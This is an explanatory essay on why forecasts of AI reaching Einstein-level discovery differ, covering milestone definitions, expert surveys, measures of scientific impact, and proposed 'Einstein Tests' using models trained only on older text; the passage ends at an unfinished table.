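# When AI might match Einstein: why the forecasts differ and how to judge them

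## The three milestones and what a forecast of them says

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will equal the great minds of history range from 2027 to the next century. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they are predicting different milestones: a machine with the working skills of a good professional, one that makes discoveries of Einstein's rank in a single science, or one that makes them in many sciences. Most of these machines run on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text. As of late 2026, these programs write software, carry out long research tasks and prove theorems.

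*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) reported that 91% of staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a survey from April and May 2026, covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with the breadth of human ability. The median AI expert on the institute's panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive, expected it in 2050.

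The same person could forecast a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and AGI twenty years later without contradiction, because the institute's definition of AGI sets many more conditions. AGI must be a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. More than half the panel must also agree that it exists. A Nobel-level discovery requires only one result in one field, at any price, from a system that may never go on sale.

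Forecasts depend on who is asked as well as on how the milestone is defined. Anthropic's staff and the US public are 52 points apart on the same expectation. Definitions of "AGI" also vary. A footnote to the institute's post describes it as beating top human performance, a higher bar than the 90th percentile. According to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term for human-level cognition across a broad range and expects it within three years.

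### Three achievements

Domain expertise means performing the established tasks of a field as well as a trained professional. A practising physicist, for example, reads the literature, sets up calculations, fits models to data, finds errors in students' derivations and writes papers. Most physicists never overturn an accepted idea, yet physics depends on them. An AI would qualify if it did a year of such work for a research group and its results were as good as those of the group's own staff. An AI that met the institute's bar for AGI in the occupation of physicist alone would more than qualify.

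Single-field genius means making contributions to one field comparable to those of its greatest figures, such as Einstein in physics. The evidence to look for is a public result that specialists have wanted for generations, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of it in November 2026, though human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Whether such a proof meets the milestone depends on how the definition divides credit between people and AI, and on whether it ranks proving an old conjecture with proposing a new theory.

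Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks it is a mistake to picture Newton or Einstein as scaled-up good students. He argues that the rare skill is asking the right question and doubting what one has learned, as Copernicus did against nearly everything written before him. His evidence is a string of anecdotes. Einstein failed his first attempt at the entrance exam for ETH Zurich, and colleagues found Barbara McClintock's thinking weird before she won a Nobel Prize. But Einstein sat that exam about two years below the usual age, and John von Neumann was very much a scaled-up good student, who took a degree in chemical engineering and a doctorate in mathematics at about the same time. If Wolf is right, forecasters can't assume that rising exam scores bring AI closer to Einstein, even if the scores reach the top of the scale.

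Von Neumann is also the example for multi-field genius, which means that a single AI system makes contributions of the highest rank in many fields. He put quantum mechanics on a rigorous mathematical footing, founded game theory with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and described the design that most computers still follow. Leibniz would be an equally good example. To match them, one AI system might, for example, prove a landmark theorem, discover a new mechanism in cell biology and develop a theory that economists adopt. It has to be the same system, because one specialised program for proteins and another for proofs would be two cases of single-field achievement.

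Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described something close to this, AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes that phrase and argues that such AI is unlikely to arrive by early 2027. The phrase describes ability, though. A system could have the ability on the day its makers finish it, while contributions take time to make and longer for a field to accept. Two people who agree on everything else can therefore give dates years apart if one is forecasting ability and the other is forecasting accepted contributions.

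### Why the order can break

An AI with multi-field genius, like von Neumann's, has single-field genius by definition, but neither kind of genius requires domain expertise. Expertise means doing the whole range of a job well, day after day, while genius depends only on the best few results. If an AI makes a thousand attempts at a famous conjecture and succeeds once, with a proof that a computer can check, it has made the contribution despite the 999 failures. A bookkeeper who failed that often would not be an expert.

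Reports from 2026 fit this picture. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), published in the same autumn as the Riemann proof, described the technology as "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". A forum post, *hurtling through 2026*, checked a list of older predictions. One was that AI would turn a one-paragraph request into an original ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired game of the genre. Two AI models that the poster consulted agreed that this had clearly not happened yet. Two opinions about one kind of game are thin evidence, but they illustrate the sort of gap to expect, because a checker can reject failed proofs, while a long game has to hold a player's interest at every step.

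The idea of a ladder still has some merit. *AI Capabilities Forecasts*, a personal newsletter, argues that levels of ability build on one another, since AI that does part of the work of programmers and researchers also speeds up the making of better AI. Expertise in AI research in particular could bring the other milestones closer, even while AI still performs poorly in law or plumbing design. A forecaster therefore cannot get a date for genius by adding a few years to a date for expertise in general.

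### Where an existing scale puts them

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers tried to bring order to such claims with a scale called "Levels of AGI", which rates systems on performance and generality (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, *Position*, 2023). Above the bottom level, performance is measured as a percentile among adults who already have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

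| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems given as examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers such as Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess machine Deep Blue |
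| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

Generality has two values: narrow, for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general, for a wide range of non-physical tasks. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, though it may reach a higher level on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1 in the general column and left every higher general level empty. That rating is out of date, but the grid is still useful because it separates depth from breadth, which people who argue about AGI often treat as the same thing.

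Domain expertise fits the grid fairly well, at Competent or Expert within one field, although a field is much wider than a single scoped task. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI sits near level 3 in the general column. Genius has no obvious place. The 99th percentile is far too low, because if the world had 50,000 physicists, 500 of them would clear it, and far fewer than 500 are Einstein's equal. Level 5 is high enough, but it measures performance on a task that is already defined. AlphaFold, for example, outperforms top scientists at predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, a task that people had set and whose answers they could check by experiment. Percentiles also need many people to attempt the same task and a way to rank their attempts. Einstein's work in 1905 was not a task of that kind, and part of what he did was to see which question to ask.

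Morris and colleagues did list creativity among the things that a future test of AGI might measure, but they didn't say how to measure it. A later framework from Google DeepMind shows how hard that is. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and propose to compare each system's uneven profile with a sample of people. They leave creativity off the list, noting that a creative product is commonly defined as both new and good, but that judgments of "good" are subjective and vary by field, especially when the product is entirely new. They would instead test ingredients of creativity, such as the ability to switch modes of thinking. Their comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, which is useful for measuring ordinary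 ability but provides almost no information about how a system compares with Einstein. They concede that even a score in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would call for further scrutiny.

Both frameworks need benchmarks to produce scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so researchers can use it to compare a system with other systems or with people, and to track progress over time. Burnell and colleagues ask that the tasks stay private, because a model whose training text included the answers may be reproducing them when it seems to reason. They also want an independent party to audit the results, and people to take the same test under the same conditions and with the same tools. Forecasters can extrapolate from scores on a good benchmark, but benchmarks are hard to apply to Einstein-level discoveries because someone has to write the scoring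 rule in advance. That is easy for a physics problem with a known solution but close to impossible for a theory that nobody has thought of.

### Reading a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when a milestone will arrive. It is most useful as a set of probabilities over years, because a single date leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. The table shows an invented forecast for single-field genius in physics.

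| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 30% | 30% |
| 2032–2036 | 15% | 45% |
| 2037–2041 | 10% | 55% |
| 2042–2046 | 8% | 63% |
| 2047–2051 | 7% | 70% |
| 2052–2100 | 10% | 80% |
| After 2100 or never | 20% | |

The mode is the most likely date. In this forecast, counting in five-year steps, it falls in 2027–2031. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is around 2039. Forecasts about AI often have this lopsided shape, with a peak in the near future because present methods might be enough, and a long tail because they might stall. The mode then comes well before the median, so two people with identical beliefs can seem a decade apart if one quotes the mode and the other the median.

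The most likely outcome in a forecast can still be unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. On average, they gave the highest probability, 35%, to level 8, a technology of the century, like electricity. They gave 24% and 11% to the two levels above it, so they thought an effect bigger than electricity's was as likely as level 8.

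The spread of a forecast matters as much as its median. In the invented forecast, the chance passes 25% in 2031 and 75% only around 2076, so anyone who plans around the median of 2039 ignores a 45-year range. Some forecasts have no median. *AI Capabilities Forecasts* puts the chance of AI that is better than most people at most tasks at 15% by the end of 2027, 30% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. The numbers never reach 50%, and it would be wrong to extrapolate until they do, because the author expects a much longer wait if current methods have not succeeded within about five years.

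A median can also depend on a condition. The institute's 2050 is the median if AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gives an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%, and by the same arithmetic it reaches 50% some seven or eight years later. These figures are rough because they combine the panel's typical answers to two separate questions. In the invented table, the same condition moves the median earlier, from 2039 to 2035.

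A more common condition is "if nobody slows development", whether through law, treaty or a company's own decision. Suppose the invented forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that nobody will, and puts the chance of arrival by 2036 at 60% if nobody does and 10% if somebody does. The overall figure is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, as in the table. Both 60% and 45% express the same opinion, but only the 60% assumes that nobody slows development. A reader who misses the "if" will think they are conflicting forecasts.

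Anyone who puts a date on one of the three milestones has to answer the following questions, whether or not the answers appear beside the date:

1. Which achievement does the date refer to, and what result would count as reaching it?
2. What test could show that an AI has the ability, when nobody can write down the answer to an undiscovered problem?
3. What has AI done already, and how much of it did people contribute?
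4. Which measured trend leads toward the milestone, and where on that trend does the threshold lie?
5. How much will AI speed up the building of better AI?
6. Will success in one field carry over to others, including those where experiments are slow and answers hard to check?
7. Which of these judgments need specialists, and should they be specialists in AI or in the field that the AI is supposed to match?

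## Stating what would count as an Einstein-level contribution

Matching Einstein could mean several things. In 1905 he explained the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, by treating light as packets of energy. The same year he published special relativity, in which time and length depend on the observer's motion. In 1915 he completed general relativity, which describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. A forecaster has to decide whether an AI must equal one of these contributions or the whole career, and whether it must find the problem itself or may solve one that people have set. The forecaster also has to decide how much help people may give, and whether the work counts when the AI finishes it or only once physicists have accepted it.

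### One contribution or a career

The oldest measure of scientific standing is a count of papers. In 1926 Alfred Lotka tallied the publications of chemists and physicists and found a regular pattern, which Black (2004), in *Lotka's law*, states in one line:

authors with n papers ≈ authors with one paper ÷ nᵃ, where a is often close to 2

With a = 2, a field of 10,000 authors would have about 6,080 with a single paper, 1,520 with two, 675 with three and 61 with ten. The expected number with exactly 100 papers is less than one. Lotka's own data fit well. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) reports that about 60% of his contributors made a single contribution.

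A language model can write a hundred papers in a day, so a high place on Lotka's curve would not prove an AI's scientific ability. Volume would matter, though, if every paper had the same chance of greatness. Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who has studied scientific genius since the 1970s, found something close to that. Sarnecka Lab (2017) summarizes his results: in the models that fit best, every paper by every scientist had equal odds of greatness, and the most eminent scholars stood out by how much they produced. If the same held for machines, an AI could produce great work just by writing enough papers.

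Sinatra, Wang and colleagues examined the role of volume in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016). They followed 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years and counted the citations each paper gathered in its first ten years. Within a career the odds were indeed equal: a physicist's most-cited paper was as likely to be the first as the last, or any in between. Between careers they were not. Some people's papers did consistently better than others', by more than a common lottery could explain, so the group gave each scientist a personal factor, Q:

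impact of a paper = Q × p

Here p is luck, the potential of the project, which everyone draws from the same distribution. Q is the scientist's ability to make use of that potential, and for most people it stays about the same throughout a career. An author with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect 30 citations for the best one. An author with a Q of 10 and the same output can expect 250. Doubling the output adds about seven citations to the weaker author's best paper and more than 50 to the stronger author's. Ranking physicists by Q also identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, and ranking them by number of papers worked worst.

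No physicist can make up for a low Q by writing more papers, but an AI conceivably could. With the values Sinatra and colleagues fitted to their data, an author with a Q of 1.2 would need roughly half a million papers for the best of them to match the best of 100 by an author with a Q of 10. This extends the fitted curve far beyond any human career, so only the order of magnitude means much. Half a million attempts might be feasible for a machine, but picking out the good one would be difficult. In mathematics a proof checker can do much of the sorting, whereas in physics somebody would have to read the papers and test the promising ones experimentally.

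One great paper hardly raises a scientist's Q. *Success and luck in creative careers*, a 2019 study that applied the model to fields including film and music, found that one-hit wonders typically have low Q values. A forecaster who requires only a single result of Einstein's rank would therefore accept a lucky hit, but matching Einstein's Q would take a career's worth of strong work.

It is less certain that Q measures talent. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) modified the model so that a person's level rises for a period, then falls back. Simkin's *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) showed that an updated model in which scientists copy citations from one another could produce the same differences without any role for talent. Sinatra and colleagues don't know where Q comes from, and allow that education or a good institution may contribute to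 it.

The Soviet physicist Lev Landau ranked physicists themselves on a logarithmic scale, with each class achieving a tenth as much as the class above. His colleague Ginzburg (2004) says in *A Tribute by Vitaly Ginzburg* that Landau made the scale "by way of a joke". Newton's place on it comes from another colleague's version, which Mitra (2006) retells in *New Einsteins need positive environment, independent spirit*.

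| Class | Physicist | Achievement, with Einstein as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Newton | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | Einstein | 1 |
| 1 | Bohr, Heisenberg, Schrödinger, Dirac | 0.32 |
| 2 | Landau, by his own later estimate | 0.03 |
| 5 | An ordinary physicist | 0.00003 |

By this arithmetic, the work of three Diracs or 32,000 ordinary physicists equals Einstein's, but only if achievements add up. Mitra thinks they don't, because money and organization help physicists in the lower classes produce more, but nobody can mass-produce physicists in the top classes. His evidence is a single example, the failure of a worldwide effort to unify three of the forces of nature. The question matters more for AI than for people because a company can run as many copies of a model as it has chips for. If achievements add up, enough copies of an ordinary AI physicist would match Einstein.

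Landau's scale also shows how imprecise the target is. *Estimating achievement from fame* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2009) points out that in the 1930s he used a different version, which put Einstein in the same class as Lorentz, Planck, Bohr and Dirac. Simkin and Roychowdhury had found that the fame of First World War fighter pilots, measured in Google hits, grew exponentially with the number of planes they shot down. If fame works the same way in physics, Einstein achieved only about twice as much as Dirac, despite having 90 times as many Google hits. Applying a formula for pilots to physicists is risky, and even for the pilots the estimates were off by more than a factor of two about 15% of the time. Still, it is sensible to conclude that Einstein's fame exaggerates the distance between him and the next few physicists, and an AI at Dirac's level would be close enough for most purposes.

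### How long the world would have waited

Another way to measure a contribution is to estimate how much later other people would have made it. This measure ignores fame and citations, and it works for a single result. The delay can be surprisingly short, because scientists often make the same discovery independently. In *Creativity in Science*, Simonton (2004) lists Newton and Leibniz with calculus, Darwin and Wallace with natural selection, and three botanists who each rediscovered Mendel's laws of inheritance within a few months in 1900. Without any one of the three botanists, the other two would still have rediscovered the laws that year. Mendel had published in 1866, so he was 34 years ahead, although hardly anyone noticed at the time.

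Without Einstein, someone else would probably have found special relativity soon, perhaps within a few years. Hendrik Lorentz already had the central equations, and Henri Poincaré had much of the rest. MathPages' *Who Invented Relativity?* reproduces a passage in which Einstein recalled that the new feature was seeing that those equations concerned space and time in general, not just electromagnetism. Near the end of his life, he thought the theory had been ripe for discovery in 1905.

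General relativity is harder to judge. Webb and Dougan (2015), in *Without Einstein it would have taken decades longer to understand gravity*, think physicists might have waited many decades for it without Einstein, but not much past 1979, when astronomers found a quasar that appears twice in the sky because gravity bends its light. That observation would have made no sense without curved space-time. Their estimate limits the delay to a little over 60 years. The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Why general relativity would've been discovered without Einstein*, describes the theory as part of a centuries-long conversation among scientists. American Scientist's *The Secret History of Gravitational Waves* notes that other physicists were working on gravity at the time. By contrast, The New Atlantis' *Einstein's Masterpiece* credits relativity almost entirely to Einstein's "singular mind".

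The mathematician David Hilbert came close to the final equations of general relativity in the same month as Einstein, who almost lost the glory to him, according to Scientific American. But Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory that summer. The race therefore shows how quickly someone else could have finished the theory, but gives little evidence of when anyone else would have started it. Estimates of how much longer the theory would have taken without Einstein are opinions, mostly from physicists, and can't be tested. A range of ten to sixty years seems reasonable.

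So an AI that is three years ahead of everyone else might equal the Einstein of special relativity but fall far short of the Einstein of general relativity. The measure should compare AI with people working without it. If several companies run similar models, each model's discovery may be only weeks ahead of its rivals', so comparing the models with each other would give them all scores close to zero. The age of an old problem is a rough guide to how far ahead the AI is, since people who have failed for 80 years were probably not about to succeed.

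A field must also have something left to find. In *Scientific genius is extinct* (2013), Simonton worried that surprising originality in the natural sciences is over, because huge teams now refine existing knowledge and no longer create disciplines. A reply on a Scientific American blog, *Is the age of scientific genius over?*, pointed out that this treats two questions as one, whether such people still exist and whether such discoveries are still there to make. AI forecasters have to separate these questions too, because an AI could have all of Einstein's ability and never make a contribution like his if physics has no discovery comparable to relativity left.

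### Finding the question

Simonton's *Creativity in Science* describes an experiment that Herbert Simon, an economist who also studied problem-solving, ran over lunch. Simon told eight colleagues, all good applied mathematicians, that he had data that followed an exponential curve at large values and a straight line at small ones. He asked them to suggest one smooth function for the whole range, and five did so within minutes. Without knowing it, they had found Max Planck's formula for the radiation of hot bodies, which earned Planck a Nobel Prize.

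Simon concluded that discovery is ordinary problem-solving, but his colleagues at lunch had done only part of Planck's work. Like them, Planck found the formula by fitting a curve, in October 1900. Over the following weeks he tried to explain why it was true. To do so he had to assume that energy comes in packets, which began quantum physics. Simon had not asked his colleagues for an explanation, and none of them reached one. Simon and his co-workers also wrote a program called BACON, which by 1983 had recovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion and Ohm's law of electric current from data. If solving a neatly posed problem is enough to count as an Einstein-level contribution, machines had already equaled great scientists by then.

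Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, offers a formula that captures the difference:

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the initial probability of the idea, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how well the scientist knew beforehand that it would be useful. The three factors stand for originality, utility and surprise. Five in eight of Simon's lunch guests found the function, so p was about 0.6. They knew exactly what the function had to do, so v might be 0.9. If u is 1, the score is 0.4 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.04. For energy packets in 1900, one might guess a p of 0.05 and a v of 0.2, which gives 0.76 with u again 1. The guesses are arbitrary, but an answer to a fully specified question will score low whatever one guesses.

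Thomas Wolf's 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model* disputes the idea that AI will soon compress a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf was a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, but when he began a PhD he was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher, unable to invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He argues that AI companies are building models that resemble him as a student, because they measure progress with hard questions whose answers somebody already knows. He expects this approach to produce what he calls "yes-men on servers".

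Wolf is unusually clear about what would change his mind. Move 37, a famously unexpected move by a Go-playing program in 2016, doesn't impress him because it was an excellent answer to a question set by the rules. An Einstein-level feat would be to invent Go. He was still making this comparison when Fortune (2025) reported on his views that June. In mathematics, he would want a link between unrelated fields that opens up a new area of research. His example from biology is CRISPR. Scientists had known about it for decades as a bacterial immune system when Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes.

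The central issue is whether asking such questions takes a separate gift or more of the skills that ordinary researchers have. The best reply to Wolf is that it seems to take more of the same skills. In the data of Sinatra and colleagues, Q rises smoothly from weak physicists to great ones, with no gap below the geniuses. This supports viewing a genius as a scaled-up researcher, but not as a scaled-up student, because Q isn't based on exam performance.

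AI has also met part of Wolf's own standard. He wrote that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) reports that the model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply. But Erdős had posed the question, and a counterexample is not yet a new area of mathematics.

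Jeannot remains doubtful, arguing that language models recombine what they have learned, whereas special relativity required physicists to abandon their framework. That contrast is too sharp, because Einstein kept Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and Lorentz's equations and discarded an assumption about time that did not fit them. A system trained on two accepted ideas might well learn to notice that they conflict.

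Wolf's argument does survive in a narrower form, since people still chose the question in the best-known AI results of 2026. Wolf thinks that shifts of the kind he describes happen once or twice a year and usually win Nobel Prizes, which is a much lower bar than relativity. Anyone he persuades should therefore also push back their date for a Nobel-level discovery. Both Wolf and Jeannot suggest testing an AI by giving it only what people knew before a discovery and seeing whether it gets there.

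### More time, more minds and more help

If one mind like Einstein's would be enough, the obvious way to get more breakthroughs is to run it faster. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed imagining a simulation of Einstein at his peak that does a thousand years of thinking in one. *Einstein-Years*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, compares this with the only evidence available, Einstein's actual 76 years of life.

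Einstein finished general relativity at 36, then spent decades on a unified theory of physics that the blogger has never seen anyone cite. The blogger attributes this to the problems he worked on rather than his age. Einstein had the right background, temperament and interests for the problems of 1905 and 1915, but the same interests later drew him to a theory that was never going to work. A thousand years of thought would produce 200 theories like relativity at his rate from 1905 to 1915, when he produced two in ten years, but almost none at his rate over the next four decades.

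One life is a tiny sample, and those decades weren't empty. In 1935, at 56, Einstein and two younger colleagues published a challenge to quantum mechanics that physicists still cite often. Around the same time he wrongly decided that gravitational waves do not exist, and American Scientist reports that he stayed skeptical for the rest of his life. The finding that a physicist's best paper can come at any point in a career also counts against any general rule that scientists run out of ideas. Still, the essay makes a good case against multiplying thinking time by a genius's output in their best years.

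The blogger's remedy is to simulate a population of scientists, with different ones emerging as physics changes. Over a century, many physicists developed the modern theory of particles, which Einstein working alone for that long would not have found. Likewise, a million copies of one AI model may be more like one Einstein with a lot of time than a community. Jeannot similarly argues that in automated research, agents built on the same model share the same blind spots. A forecaster who relies on the number of copies is also assuming that developers can make them think differently.

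People can supply some of that variety themselves, which raises the question of how much of their help a definition should allow. Jeannot distinguishes AI as a partly independent researcher from AI as a tool, such as AlphaFold, for which people frame the problem and design the training. His example of the first is Claude Opus 4.6, which in February 2026 solved a combinatorics problem in a few hours, after some thirty explorations. The problem still came from a person, the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had been working on it for several weeks.

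Requiring an AI to work entirely alone would hold it to a stricter standard than Einstein met. He learned the geometry he needed for general relativity from his friend Marcel Grossmann, and he tried out his ideas on colleagues for years. A fair rule would let an AI read, ask specialists and have its errors corrected, as long as nobody tells it which question to pursue or which idea will answer that question.

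### When the work counts

Einstein had the first idea for general relativity in 1907. He declared the theory complete on November 25, 1915, as Smithsonian Magazine's *The Theory of Relativity, Then and Now* recounts. Astronomers confirmed it in 1919, when they photographed stars near the Sun during a total eclipse and found them shifted as he had predicted. From then on he was "the man who replaced Newton's theory of gravity", in the words of Science News Explores' *Einstein taught us*. He received the 1921 Nobel Prize for the photoelectric effect, which he had explained 16 years earlier, but never received one for relativity.

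Einstein himself reached "Einstein level" in 1915 if general relativity counts from when he completed it, and in 1919 if it counts from when others confirmed it. If the standard is a Nobel Prize for the work itself, general relativity never met it. Recognition often takes longer than four years. Frank Wilczek won the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for his first published paper, which appeared in 1973.

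Faster thinking does little to shorten this kind of delay. A German expedition set out to test Einstein's ideas during a 1914 eclipse, but war prevented the observations, and astronomers had to wait for another suitable eclipse. In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can check a formal proof within hours. Citations take years to accumulate in every field. Sinatra and colleagues count them over ten years, so nobody could calculate a comparable Q for an AI's 2026 papers before 2036.

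Simonton (2016) proposed a very demanding standard for a new scientific genius in physics. The candidate would need a theory of everything that unifies all four fundamental forces, makes surprising predictions that experiments can test, and rests on few assumptions. The theory would also have to require extensive changes to introductory textbooks. Even a correct theory could take decades to meet that last condition.

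### Four definitions and their dates

The definitions below are all possible readings of single-field genius. A forecaster could give a different date for each without changing their beliefs about AI.

| Definition | What the AI must do | How it moves the date |
|---|---|---|
| A posed problem, with help | Solve a famous problem that people chose, with people suggesting strategies | Earliest. In mathematics, the OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 arguably meets it already |
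| A found problem, without direction | Choose the question and answer it, at least ten years before people without AI would have | Later, by a little if finding questions is a matter of degree and by a lot if Wolf is right |
| A found problem, with recognition | Do the same, and have specialists confirm and adopt the result | Later again: about four years on the precedent of general relativity, 30 or more if a prize must follow, and possibly only months in mathematics |
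| A career | Make several such contributions to one field with the same AI system, all of them recognized | Latest. One lucky hit no longer counts, and although copies can work in parallel, each result has to wait for its own confirmation |

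## Testing a model on a discovery it has never seen

Each of these definitions asks for a discovery that nobody has made yet, so nobody can write the exam in advance. A cut-off test gets around the problem by using an old discovery. Testers train a model only on text from before, say, general relativity, then see whether it can come up with the theory. The testers know the answer, and the model can't have read it. The procedure has five steps:

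1. Choose a discovery with a well-documented history.
2. Collect the text that existed before it and remove anything later.
3. Train a new model on that text alone.
4. Give the model the problems or observations that the discoverer started from.
5. Judge whether its answer amounts to the discovery.

Telling a modern model to reason as if the year were 1904 is cheaper than training a new one, but the model may use later knowledge anyway. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) calls this temporal leakage and measures it as the share of an answer's factual claims that come from after the permitted date. That measure misses later knowledge that shapes an answer without being stated. A model that never mentions Einstein may still focus on the right puzzle because its training data includes the solution.

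Another shortcut is to disguise the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark results as puzzles without the specialist vocabulary. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much the names matter. A model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) was given five pairs of rival explanations, three from the history of science and two invented, and had to pick the explanation in each pair that reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time with the names replaced, when guessing would give 50%.

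The pair that set Einstein against Lorentz was an exception. The model got it right in all 12 trials, even with the pair disguised. Either the model could judge this case on its merits or it recognized the case despite the disguise, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Testing a model that has never read about Einstein would settle the question.

### Two versions of the Einstein Test

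Two proposals from 2026 share the name "Einstein Test". In the more detailed one, from May, developers hand over their system and its training procedure. An expert committee then chooses a discovery the system has not seen and supplies everything people knew before that discovery. The testers describe the problems scientists faced at the time, without pointing to facts whose importance became clear only later.

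The system may also ask for experiments. The experts provide any data that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. If the equipment of the time was not good enough, the system may design another approach, which the experts must carry out. To pass, the system must reach a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

The test ends when the system declares success, gives up or insists on a wrong answer. Einstein would have failed under the last rule, because in 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann published incorrect equations for gravity, and he spent two years trying to justify them before dropping them. A fairer rule would let the system find its own mistakes, as Einstein did.

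In the second part of the May proposal, a system gets all of today's knowledge, ideally after passing the historical test, and has to make a new breakthrough in a chosen field. Making one would be single-field genius, so this part can confirm that the milestone has been reached but can't give early warning of it. The proposal leaves open how many old discoveries a system must reproduce, and how much time and computing it may use.

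Demis Hassabis described the other version at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he would count success as AGI, which he thought likely to arrive after 2030. The test fits his view that AGI must come up with groundbreaking conjectures, not only solve them, which heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports from an interview in Davos. Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) attributes to him a variant in which the system has knowledge only up to 1901 and must derive special relativity.

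The cut-off year for the model's training text matters a great deal. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects in a small enough region. He had also used that principle to calculate how much the Sun should bend starlight, and Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into a single geometry. A model with a full physics library up to 1911 would start with all of this. It would still have to replace the force of gravity with curved space-time and find the right equations, which took Einstein four years. A model with a 1906 cut-off would also have to find the equivalence principle, which Einstein called the happiest thought of his life.

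### What the first models produced

Several groups began building models for such tests in 2026, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a summary of a *Nature* feature. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one on text from before 1900 and called the project Machina Mirabilis. He wanted it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. For quantum mechanics, he gave the model descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect. For general relativity, he gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a person in a closed box can't tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the box is accelerating upward.

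Most of the answers failed. The model imitated the language of old physics without connecting one phenomenon to another. Its best answer, on the photoelectric effect, included the suggestion that light breaks up into a great many independent pulses. That is close to Einstein's packets of energy, but the model did not develop the idea.

The phrase may not have been new. In the late 1890s the physicist George Stokes described X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in the ether, so the model could have taken the wording from its training text and applied it to ordinary light. That would still be a small step of its own, but Einstein went further. He tied the energy of each packet to the color of the light and predicted how the energy of the ejected electrons would change with color.

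Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) introduce a larger model, talkie, in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. They used text only up to the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to then. That cutoff is too late to test the model on relativity, so they suggest later targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and a 1942 patent for xerography.

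Levine and colleagues have not reported a rediscovery of either, but they did test whether the model could learn to program, even though its training text contained nothing about digital computers. They showed it several short Python programs and asked for new ones, giving it 100 tries at each problem. It solved a few, all with single lines of code or small changes to the examples. In its best result, it was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly as models got larger. This is real generalization beyond the training text, but it is still very far from discovering relativity.

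*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces a third model, TypewriterLM, and compares it with the others on standard tests. One of these, ARC-Easy, is a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where random guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC-Easy score |
|---|---|---|---|
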